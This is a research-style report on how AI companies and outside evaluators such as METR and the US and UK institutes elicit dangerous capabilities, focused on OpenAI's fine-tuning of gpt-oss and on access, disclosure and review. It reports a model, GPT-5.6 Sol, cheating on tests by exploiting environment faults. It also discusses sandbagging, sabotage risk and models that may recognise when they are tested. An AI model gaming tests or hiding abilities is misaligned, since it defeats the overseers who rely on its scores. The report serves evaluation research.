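Wallace and colleagues do report one comparison with o4-mini, but they made it to test how much biology training text mattered. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the text that gpt-oss first learned from, and had cut several other biology datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini. If biology text mattered a great deal, o4-mini should have done better on biology tests than its general ability would predict. The team removed o4-mini's refusals with the same data they had used for gpt-oss, and the two models scored about the same.

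Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much, or not quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That seems too strong, because the comparison tested the effect of halving some datasets. It provides little evidence about the documents that the filter removed entirely, which are the ones an attacker would want to restore. Wallace and colleagues list this among their limitations, saying that restoring those documents could bring gains beyond what reinforcement learning achieved.

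### From the scores to "below High"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, rather than Wallace and colleagues, was responsible for deciding whether gpt-oss was High. It reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the threshold in biology or cybersecurity, even with "robust fine-tuning". The paper's argument for this conclusion is that the trained gpt-oss was no better than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

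The comparison is fair and, if anything, favors gpt-oss. In biology, gpt-oss had extra training aimed at the tests, while the version of o3 used had only its refusals removed. Even so, o3 scored 11 points higher on ProtocolQA and 6.5 points higher on TroubleshootingBench. The two models scored almost the same on the other two main tests.

The claim about o3 is the weaker step. OpenAI had described o3 and o4-mini as "on the cusp" of helping novices, and METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests in use at the time, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, three months after o3's release and less than a month before gpt-oss's, OpenAI began to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology. So o3 was a reference point very close to the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in biology in advance, but did not share them.

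Most of the argument in biology therefore rests on the two troubleshooting tests. The trained model scored 25.8 points below the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA and 10.7 points below the indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench. Each gap is about ten times the gain from the biology training. To close them, an attacker would have to do far better than OpenAI did, with a weaker training system. Such an attempt is unlikely to succeed, which is the best reason to accept the conclusion for a model of this size and date.

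The gap would matter less if OpenAI's run had been weak, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why it may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training sets were small and patchy. The hacking set, for example, was strong on cryptography but had no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Their scaffolds provided little beyond a browser or a terminal, although other researchers have improved hacking scores with scaffolds that track progress and delegate parts of the job to other copies of the model. A patient attacker could improve both the training sets and the scaffolds without a better training system than OpenAI's.

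The model's knowledge was also a limit, because reinforcement learning adds little knowledge and the team did no further pre-training (the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text). The browser partly made up for this, as the 8.4-point gain on tacit knowledge suggests. But it can't supply information that isn't online, and it helped least on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures.

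Given these gaps, the scores are accurately described as lower bounds on what the model can do, and OpenAI says in the cybersecurity part of its card that they probably are. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the aim of the study as a rough "upper bound" on the harm that adversaries could do. Calling the result an upper bound assumes that few real attackers would do better than OpenAI's staff. That is plausible for the months after release but harder to defend for later years, as methods improve and the downloaded copies remain in use.

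#### Self-improvement

OpenAI's framework tracks a third category, AI self-improvement, but the team did no extra training for it. A model reaches High in this category if it is worth as much to each OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant. Wallace and colleagues say they left it out because the model was far below that level and its ordinary training had already included many software and research tasks, so they expected a little more to make hardly any difference.

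This is still a prediction, though the hacking results lend it some support, since there too the model had already had long training with tools and gained little from more. On a test that asks models to reproduce code changes by OpenAI's own engineers, the gpt-oss models scored only two points below o4-mini, according to OpenAI. The inability claim is credible because o4-mini and o3 were below High in this category, not because OpenAI measured what training could add. By the labels used for the closed models, the self-improvement claim counts as "other fine-tuning or a helpful-only model reported", because Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI also tested the version without refusals.

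#### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would noticeably increase the biological danger from open models. It concluded that it would not, because on most tests some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The table supports this for tacit knowledge and the long weapon questions, but on TroubleshootingBench the trained gpt-oss scored about seven points higher than the best rival.

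Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the rival models had none of the extra training, so the comparison understates those models' worst case. If training would also improve DeepSeek's or Alibaba's model, gpt-oss adds less to what attackers already have than the scores suggest, and the comparison errs on the side of caution about added risk. But it leaves out convenience. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the things test scores don't capture.

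A model that adds little risk is not necessarily below High. Successive releases could each add only a little risk and still reach High together, which is why Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk.

The later version of the paper, for the ICLR 2026 conference, emphasizes added risk more. Wallace and colleagues ended the August 2025 abstract by writing that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the conference version, they write instead that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The findings in the abstract are otherwise the same, including that the trained model underperforms o3.

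## Have third-party evaluators fine-tuned the models they tested?

Outside evaluators have mostly tried to raise a model's score by changing its prompts and scaffold, without fine-tuning it. The method that the US and British governments set out for their joint tests in late 2024 has no training step. METR describes no training in its reports on DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The case closest to an exception is gpt-oss. OpenAI trained a version of it on hazardous biology tasks, and SecureBio helped test that version.

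### The joint government tests of 2024

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both closed models, shortly before their release. The institutes are now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, respectively.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first tested Claude on a development set, a group of tasks reserved for making adjustments. They looked for problems that might be holding the model back, changed the prompts and the test environment, and then ran the full set. They had access for a limited period and expected users to find further ways to improve the model's performance. For firmer conclusions, they recommended more time, more resources, a wider range of agent designs (an agent is a model running in a scaffold) and monitoring of the released model, but they did not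 list fine-tuning among these recommendations.

The o1 tests followed the same procedure. OpenAI supplied a version without all the safeguards planned for release, and it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but some scores still look too low. In one UK AISI test that involves working with tools that may be faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. The institutes do not explain the gap, but they say a version better optimised for tool use might score higher on many of the tests. Reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools is an obvious way to make one.

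UK AISI also tested o1 on 47 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 79% of those at the level of a technical non-expert, while the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities because of time constraints and other limitations. It had tried only one type of agent and had not specialised it for individual tasks.

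US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and stopped each attempt after 100 messages. o1 solved 45% of the challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best older model. It also kept solving challenges at message counts where the other models had levelled off, so a higher limit might have raised its score without any training. Both institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they warn that their results may therefore understate what the models can do.

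These results are not inability claims, and the institutes state that they do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. The caveats matter more when a developer makes such a claim about the same model, as OpenAI did when it rated o1 Low for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests but omits their findings, so its readers do not see UK AISI's warning about the ceiling. UK AISI withheld its biology findings for both models, so the two reports don't show how it elicited that capability.

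### An open-weight model that METR could have trained

An evaluator can train an open-weight model. For *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR tested a copy of the model hosted by a third party, with no involvement from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. METR spent less than a week improving the scaffold. The final version had the model propose six possible commands at each step, rate them and carry out the best. METR calls this kind of scaffold work "elicitation", so training falls outside its definition of the term.

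With that scaffold, R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts about 35 minutes, slightly better than o1-preview. METR described its elicitation as only moderate and expected that post-training for agentic work (long tasks with tools) would probably improve the result.

R1's mistakes make that expectation plausible. The model sometimes invented the output of a tool it had not called. When told to make exactly one call, it occasionally made several or none, and it recovered poorly from errors in its own code. Like gpt-oss's poor time management, these are largely bad habits that reinforcement learning might correct. METR's tasks already had the automatic scoring that such training needs, but 76 tasks is a small suite, and METR would have had to train on different ones.

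However, the comparison with DeepSeek-V3 suggests that not every kind of reinforcement learning would have helped. DeepSeek made R1 largely by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, focusing heavily on mathematics and code. R1 beat V3 by 30 and 38 percentage points on two programming benchmarks, according to the DeepSeek figures that METR cites. On METR's own tasks, V3 scored slightly under 33 minutes and R1 slightly over 35. R1's better programming carried over very little to long tasks with tools, so an RL elicitation run would probably have needed tasks much closer to those in the test.

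METR's firmest negative conclusion was about AI research, where it had done the least elicitation. It judged that R1 probably could not speed up algorithmic progress significantly, based on six research-engineering tasks for which it had no separate development set. R1's low scores on these tasks support that conclusion for the model as released, but they are weaker evidence about a copy that a machine-learning team had trained for this work.

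METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven publications from September 2024 to November 2025. METR partnered with the developer on eight of them. The other three had no company involvement and cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. METR therefore had no help from developers on the models it was freest to train.

### Tests of closed models in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI commissioned a broad set of outside tests for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and described the evaluators' access in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators got early versions of the model and selected internal results. Those working on biology and cybersecurity could test it with and without its safety mitigations. Several others could read the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging not visible in its final answers.

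The outside work on GPT-5 included SecureBio's virology test and a cybersecurity assessment by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs). OpenAI does not mention letting any of these organisations fine-tune GPT-5, though one of them may have been able to. The forms of access it does describe deal with refusals and sandbagging, and would not show what training could add.

Evaluators often have very little time with a model. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

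METR had fuller access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but METR (2026) does not mention any training. METR could use the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, through OpenAI's API. It could also read the raw reasoning, and it had a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

Training would not have solved the main problem with this test, which was cheating. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with its own scaffold, a design called ReAct. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

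- If cheating counts as failure, as in METR's standard method, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
- If METR discards those attempts, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Outcome-based reinforcement learning on the same tasks could have made the problem worse, because it reinforces whatever the grader rewards, including undetected cheating.

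METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Such evidence is reasonable for a threshold as high as Critical, but it concerns models as their developers built them and doesn't include an estimate of how further training on research tasks would change Sol.

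The test tasks can also limit what an evaluation can measure. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. If RL elicitation had made the model much better, this suite could hardly have measured the difference.

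The table compares the access and caveats in these tests.

| Evaluator and model | Access | Time | Training by the evaluator | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI and UK AISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Pre-release version | A limited period | Not part of the stated procedure | Users will probably find ways to improve performance |
| US AISI and UK AISI, o1 (2024) | Pre-release version without all safeguards | A limited period | Not part of the stated procedure | UK AISI could not assess the ceiling |
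| METR, DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Hosted copy of a model with public weights | Less than a week on the scaffold | None described | Post-training would probably improve performance |
| Several organisations, GPT-5 (2025) | Early versions; reduced mitigations for biology and cyber tests | Not given in OpenAI's account | Not mentioned in OpenAI's account | Varies by evaluator |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning | Not stated | None mentioned | No robust time-horizon estimate |

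The table does not cover the two government institutes' tests after 2024, which include tests of the open-weight DeepSeek and Kimi models and the closed Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The 2024 procedure does not show whether the institutes trained any of those models.

### Where fine-tuning falls among the forms of access

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs. Black-box access can include helpful-only versions, raw reasoning and switched-off safety filters, so METR's access to Sol was black-box even though it was much broader than a customer's. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators fine-tune it on their own data, without the developer filtering that data. White-box access adds full access to the model's internal states and lets evaluators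 choose the loss function, the mathematical rule that determines how training changes the parameters.

Charnock and colleagues don't list reinforcement learning separately, and it could fall under either of their upper two access levels, grey-box or white-box. An evaluator could supply tasks and a grader while the developer's system did the training, as in OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service. That is close to fine-tuning on custom data, so grey-box access would probably be enough. Evaluators who wanted to design the training algorithm themselves would need white-box access. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model by January 2026.

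They also interpret the European Union's Code of Practice, which calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. They read this as requiring at least black-box access, which they consider current best practice. They describe grey-box access as the state of the art and white-box access as going beyond it. They concede that the code is open to interpretation. If they are right, a developer could satisfy the code without letting any outsider train its model.

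The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations, has a narrower rule. Charnock and colleagues report that it recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users can fine-tune the model. The rule would have applied to o4-mini once OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning to customers, and it applies to every open-weight model. It would not apply to a closed model that customers can only prompt, even if the threat model includes someone stealing the weights.

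### Why evaluators seldom train the models

Developers have reasons to withhold training access. Fine-tuning a model on hazardous tasks leaves the evaluator with a more dangerous model, and with a data set and method that could help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the parameters on their own servers and offering training through an interface. They consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today.

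Time is the harder constraint. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outsiders longer. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests, so preparing an RL elicitation run would be difficult. The developer may also change the model during those weeks, so the evaluator could finish training a version that the developer won't release.

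Testing after release would remove the deadline, and US AISI and UK AISI said in 2024 that they planned more extensive post-release tests. For an open-weight model, though, the results would come too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results for gpt-oss, but not to repeat the training. It cites cost and argues that large worst-case experiments need infrastructure and skills that are uncommon outside the major AI companies, so an independent attempt probably wouldn't have revealed the worst case.

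This argument is sound but incomplete. An outside team with a weaker training system would probably have elicited less capability from gpt-oss than OpenAI did, and OpenAI would have learned little from a poor result. But Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could afford and run reinforcement learning. If such attackers are realistic enough to plan for, a well-funded government institute should be able to assemble a comparable team. OpenAI could also have run the training itself on tasks and graders that an outsider designed, so the outsider would not have needed its own training infrastructure.

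Confidentiality affects replication too. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that an exact replication may be infeasible if it depends on a company's secret techniques or on systems the company can't share securely. Reinforcement-learning methods are among a developer's more valuable secrets, so this problem is probably worse for RL elicitation than for prompts.

Outsiders who do get special access may also need permission to publish what they find. OpenAI has released sample excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One requires them to submit publications to OpenAI for written approval and treats any output from a non-public version of a model as confidential. A helpful-only version or one trained for hacking would normally never be released, so results from it would presumably stay confidential even after the ordinary model came out. Another excerpt ends confidentiality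 after two years, except for trade secrets.

OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

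### Reviewing a method and repeating it

The review of the gpt-oss work took several weeks. OpenAI gave the assessors details of its training approach and transcripts of the model's attempts at the tests, and collected their recommendations. OpenAI says the feedback changed the final training process, and it published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others.

In a methods review, reviewers check whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure and leaves out anything important. For RL elicitation, they can point out that the training tasks don't resemble the real threat, or that the attacker in the threat model would have a better scaffold. Their advice is most useful while the developer can still act on it. A replication that starts after the work is finished can't improve the original run.

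The Frontier Model Forum notes, however, that a methods review cannot catch errors in implementation or problems that appear only when the tests run. That weakness is serious for reinforcement learning. If a faulty grader marked a fifth of correct solutions as wrong, the model would learn less than it should, and the small gain might look like evidence that it had reached its limit. A reviewer who read only a description of the grader might miss the fault. Transcripts would help if they covered the training run as well as the final tests and the reviewer checked a sample of the grades.

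An independent run could expose that kind of error. As with a developer's own run, success would be stronger evidence than failure. If outsiders trained the model past the threshold and their test was sound, they would refute the claim that the model can't reach it, however modest their equipment. The shortage of expertise that OpenAI describes is therefore a good reason not to rely on a failed replication, but a weaker reason not to attempt one.

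The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to focus replication on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. By that standard, gpt-oss's biology results were a reasonable candidate for replication, because OpenAI's case relied on a comparison with o3, which was itself close to the threshold. Anyone with the skill and hardware has been able to attempt this since OpenAI published the model's parameters, although they would have to build their own version of the training system.

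METR now both evaluates models and reviews developers' own risk assessments. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists examples of both, including METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It also explains how to analyse evidence that exists only inside a company, such as incident records and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. An evaluator with access to such evidence could ask for results from training the developer had already done on research tasks, so the evaluator wouldn't have to train the model.

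## How have outside reviewers judged the elicitation?

Outside reviewers have mostly criticized developers for giving models weak tools and too few attempts, and for not explaining their conclusions. They mention a lack of training much less often. It is the main complaint of former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, but he objects to the lack of any task-specific training, not reinforcement learning in particular. When METR reviewed OpenAI's RL elicitation on gpt-oss, it asked for better training data and a clear statement of what would count as High capability.

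### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

METR published its account of the gpt-oss review in October 2025. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned better elicitation or extra tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. A proposal to spend three months building practice networks for the hacking run would have been out of scope, even though an attacker with a downloaded copy of the model would not face that time limit.

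METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared what an early draft of Wallace and colleagues' paper and the published version said about how OpenAI decides that a model is High. OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential, so readers know that the two versions differed on this point but not how.

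METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table gives its own count of what OpenAI did with them.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

Only one of the four urgent elicitation items changed the training. METR asked for biology data more like ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added the synthetic protocols in which o3 had planted mistakes. The other three were requests to report how scores rise with more computing at test time, what resources a low-budget attacker would have, and how often the model refused before and after training. The added reporting helped readers judge the result but did not make the model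 more capable.

OpenAI and METR also describe some of the changes differently. OpenAI says it added plots of performance against the number of attempts for both biology and hacking. METR found such plots for one test but still counted the change as implemented.

The totals are hard to reconcile. METR counts eight items as implemented and one as partly addressed, and it interprets OpenAI's model card to mean that the company adopted nine of METR's 17. But OpenAI doesn't break its figures down by reviewer. It counts 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the outside expert Daniel Kang, and says it acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, the other two reviewers made five between them. Yet METR marked only six as urgent, so the other two would have made six urgent recommendations, more than their total of five. Presumably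 OpenAI merged or split some items when it counted.

#### What OpenAI rejected, and why

In an appendix to the card, OpenAI explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations. These probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR considers all six of its own urgent recommendations at least partly addressed.

One recommendation from outside reviewers was to take the best of several attempts (best-of-N) in every test. OpenAI said it had already tried this in part and expected little from rerunning everything. Wallace and colleagues' results give some support to that expectation, since similar methods had added little in either field.

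Another reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test gave the same safety signal. Keeping it favoured the claim of inability, since the trained model fell furthest below the experts on ProtocolQA. But METR had also treated the test as especially important, and had asked for it to be checked and justified rather than removed.

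The third suggestion was about attackers who put most questions to a strong closed model and turn to gpt-oss only for those the closed model refuses. The reviewer apparently wanted a score for the two models combined. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, leaving few for gpt-oss to answer. This is a fair account of those tests, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's question, because closed models would refuse far more often during real weapons work.

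By OpenAI's count, that leaves eight less urgent recommendations that it did not act on. OpenAI does not give its reasons in the card, but METR says OpenAI explained the rejections to METR.

#### The unpublished criteria for High

METR's remaining complaint is that OpenAI has published neither its criteria for the High threshold nor a justification for them. METR had asked for both, including which expert baselines a model must beat. OpenAI lists this item as implemented because it clarified its criteria and explained what ProtocolQA adds, but METR considers it only partly addressed.

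OpenAI told METR that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. The mention of safeguards is odd, since a model's capability doesn't depend on them. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI cited internal thresholds for biology but didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for setting them. Under a compromise METR proposes, OpenAI could keep revising the thresholds but would show each update to the public or outside reviewers before running any test that relies on it.

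Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how well the scores support the inability claim, however good the elicitation was. METR couldn't have settled this even with the thresholds, because OpenAI had asked only whether the justification was clear, not whether it was correct.

#### A more sceptical reading

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, commented on the gpt-oss tests after the release. He thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for low or moderate effort, by which he meant that the company had not done much research into how to bring out a model's biological abilities. He did not dispute the charts, but he did not accept that they ruled out High capability in biology. He estimated a chance of about 25% that gpt-oss would, in hindsight, turn out to have met that threshold, and about 35% for o3.

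Put side by side, the two figures suggest where his doubt lies. If o3 is at least as capable as the trained gpt-oss, as OpenAI found, then gpt-oss can be High only if o3 is too. All of his 25% then falls inside the 35%, and if he were sure that o3 was below High, he would have little reason to worry about gpt-oss. On this reading, most of his doubt concerns OpenAI's earlier verdict on o3 and rather little of it concerns the reinforcement learning. (He might, of course, also have allowed for an attacker who trains gpt-oss past o3.)

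Greenblatt approved of OpenAI's choice of outside experts and, tentatively, of the release itself, but he noted that nobody outside OpenAI could tell what those experts thought of the overall conclusion. Two months later, METR reported that it had not been asked to assess that conclusion, which partly explains the gap.

### Attempts, tools and unexplained verdicts

Critics of the tests on closed models have raised more basic issues than reinforcement learning. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs two websites that track AI companies' safety work, argued that the companies' published results mostly failed to support their claims that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He said the companies tested their models poorly and didn't explain how they got from the scores to the conclusion.

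His best-known example of poor testing comes from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which a score of 1 corresponds very roughly to an expert's performance. On part of this benchmark, Anthropic obtained 0.21 from the model often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 0.24 from its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the older model. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's result for the same model, a gap ten times as large as the one between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

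Anthropic had already written that its infrastructure differed from METR's, that the scores were not directly comparable, and that it hoped to reduce the differences. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to say how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation. He argued that if most of it did, Anthropic's scores meant very little. He also admitted that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he had not looked into it. The 0.30 gap may therefore partly reflect how each organisation combined scores from repeated runs, and it would be wrong to attribute all of it to weaker elicitation.

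The number of attempts allowed per task can alone make a large difference to a score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman thought the second figure was closer to the model's real usefulness, because researchers can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. He criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for still allowing only one attempt on such tasks.

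Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts at each task, because if a model passes a task one time in ten, somebody can probably improve it to pass much more often. The argument for RL elicitation is nearly the same. A model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a ten-attempt test would usually detect the ability, and reinforcement learning would have plenty of successes to reinforce. Repeated attempts are therefore an easy way to find tasks on which training might help, but they can't show how much it would help.

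The most extreme case he cites is Meta's. Its models scored poorly on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, and the company concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Other researchers then let models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one of the tests rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version of the tests, Meta listed the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept its method.

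Google's hacking tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro left less room for error. The model passed the company's early-warning threshold, apparently by solving four of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set, but Google still judged it to be below the level that would count as dangerous. Google had withheld internet access for security reasons and hardly described its elicitation. Stein-Perlman guessed that the model would do much better with a better scaffold. Since it had apparently already solved a third of the hardest challenges, even a modest gain could have mattered.

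#### The missing explanations

Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI judged o3 to be just short of helping novices without explaining what result would have shown that it could help them. Google was no clearer about Gemini 2.5 Pro in biology. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, and based its conclusion on red-teaming that it did not describe in detail. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly without saying what they meant or which tests determined its conclusion.

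He thought companies could easily fix this by saying how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, whereas better elicitation would cost them more. He was also unsure either would help much, because he did not expect test results to have much influence on what companies train or release.

Part of his criticism soon stopped applying. In a follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that they relied on safeguards rather than on the models being incapable. But they admitted this only about helping extremists, not states. They still claimed inability for states, the actors most able to pay for further training, and their claims about hacking, AI research and smaller models were also unchanged.

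### Reviews of what companies disclose

Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he chose his examples to make a point. Reed and colleagues were more systematic, checking the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the 23 criteria of the STREAM reporting standard. Two analysts worked independently on most of the tests. At least one company met each of 16 criteria in full or in part. No company met the other seven, one of which requires a sufficiently detailed description of elicitation.

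The three companies gave some basic information, but not enough detail for readers to tell whether a score came close to the model's real ability or whether a better-fitted method would have changed it. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold such details because publishing them could help attackers or competitors, or may not have thought them important. They list prompting, scaffolding, sampling and test-time computing power as choices that affect a score, but they do not list further training.

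One of their examples still bears on RL elicitation. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which each question has one correct option, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement because neither model could score much higher on it. If OpenAI had trained o3 on virology and measured the result with the easier version, it might have seen no gain and wrongly concluded that training added nothing.

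Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. They caution that three reports from one spring may not be representative. They also have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), a position paper, argues that companies rarely report results both with and without safety measures, and that the results they do report are often too vague to guide policy. Reporting both would help distinguish a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it, but would not show how much training could improve the model's performance.

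The most recent of these reviews is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The elicitation indicator, one of six under risk assessment, covers how openly a company discloses its elicitation strategy, so a company could in principle do well on it by fully describing a weak effort.

Experts convened by the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and failed Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. These grades are a weak measure of elicitation, because the experts graded the whole category and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute's summary does credit Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and of scheming, but not in tests of biology or hacking, where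 an attacker's further training of a model matters most. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, since it can't verify them.

### Elicitation in a review of sabotage risk

In 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own while its developer or customers are using it. Part of its argument was that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the overall conclusion. Two of its criticisms concern elicitation, and METR rated both as minor.

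The first was that Anthropic had not tried very expensive scaffolds, such as voting over 1,000 samples. METR found it plausible that these would make Opus 4 reliable on many hour-long software tasks. It did not think this would change the conclusion, because such scaffolds are impractical and serious sabotage would require far more capability than hour-long tasks do.

METR also questioned Anthropic's argument about sandbagging. Anthropic reasoned that it had worked hard to train Opus 4 to perform reliably, and that it would be very difficult for a model to keep underperforming during such training. In effect, Anthropic was treating its ordinary training as a form of elicitation. METR replied that Anthropic had not described the training in enough detail. If the training consisted mostly of short tasks, for example, the model could still hide an ability at long ones. An RL elicitation run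 would have the same problem, because its value as a check on sandbagging depends on how closely its tasks resemble those in the test.

METR did not object that Anthropic had left out RL elicitation. The omission matters less for sabotage risk because nobody retrains the model in Anthropic's sabotage scenarios. The model has to act with the abilities it already has, so extra training would mainly serve to expose any it was hiding. METR did suggest a broadly similar test for the future, which would fine-tune a model to recognise when it is being tested and then measure how well it can do so.

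In a checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that METR's access was enough to get performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally, and that no capability depended on tools or methods METR didn't know about. Anthropic answered, but METR can't publish the answers. METR's standard of elicitation is demanding for the model as it exists, and sensible for assessing sabotage. It would not be enough to support a claim about attackers with fine-tuning access, because a company can't have seen the results of a training run it never did.

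Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new.

### Who asks for training?

A few critics say that evaluators should train the models they test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats or under-elicit capabilities. An evaluator can be more confident that it has missed nothing if it has an advantage over attackers, such as access to a model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities. That advantage largely disappears once the weights are public or stolen, because attackers then have the same access.

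Adler goes further in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He argues that companies underestimate their models' risks unless they build and test versions specially trained to show the full extent of a dangerous ability, such as designing a new biological weapon. Writing before OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, he praised OpenAI as the only company to have committed to such tests, but he found little public evidence that it was carrying them out. He thought companies unwilling or unable to run these tests could make smaller improvements first.

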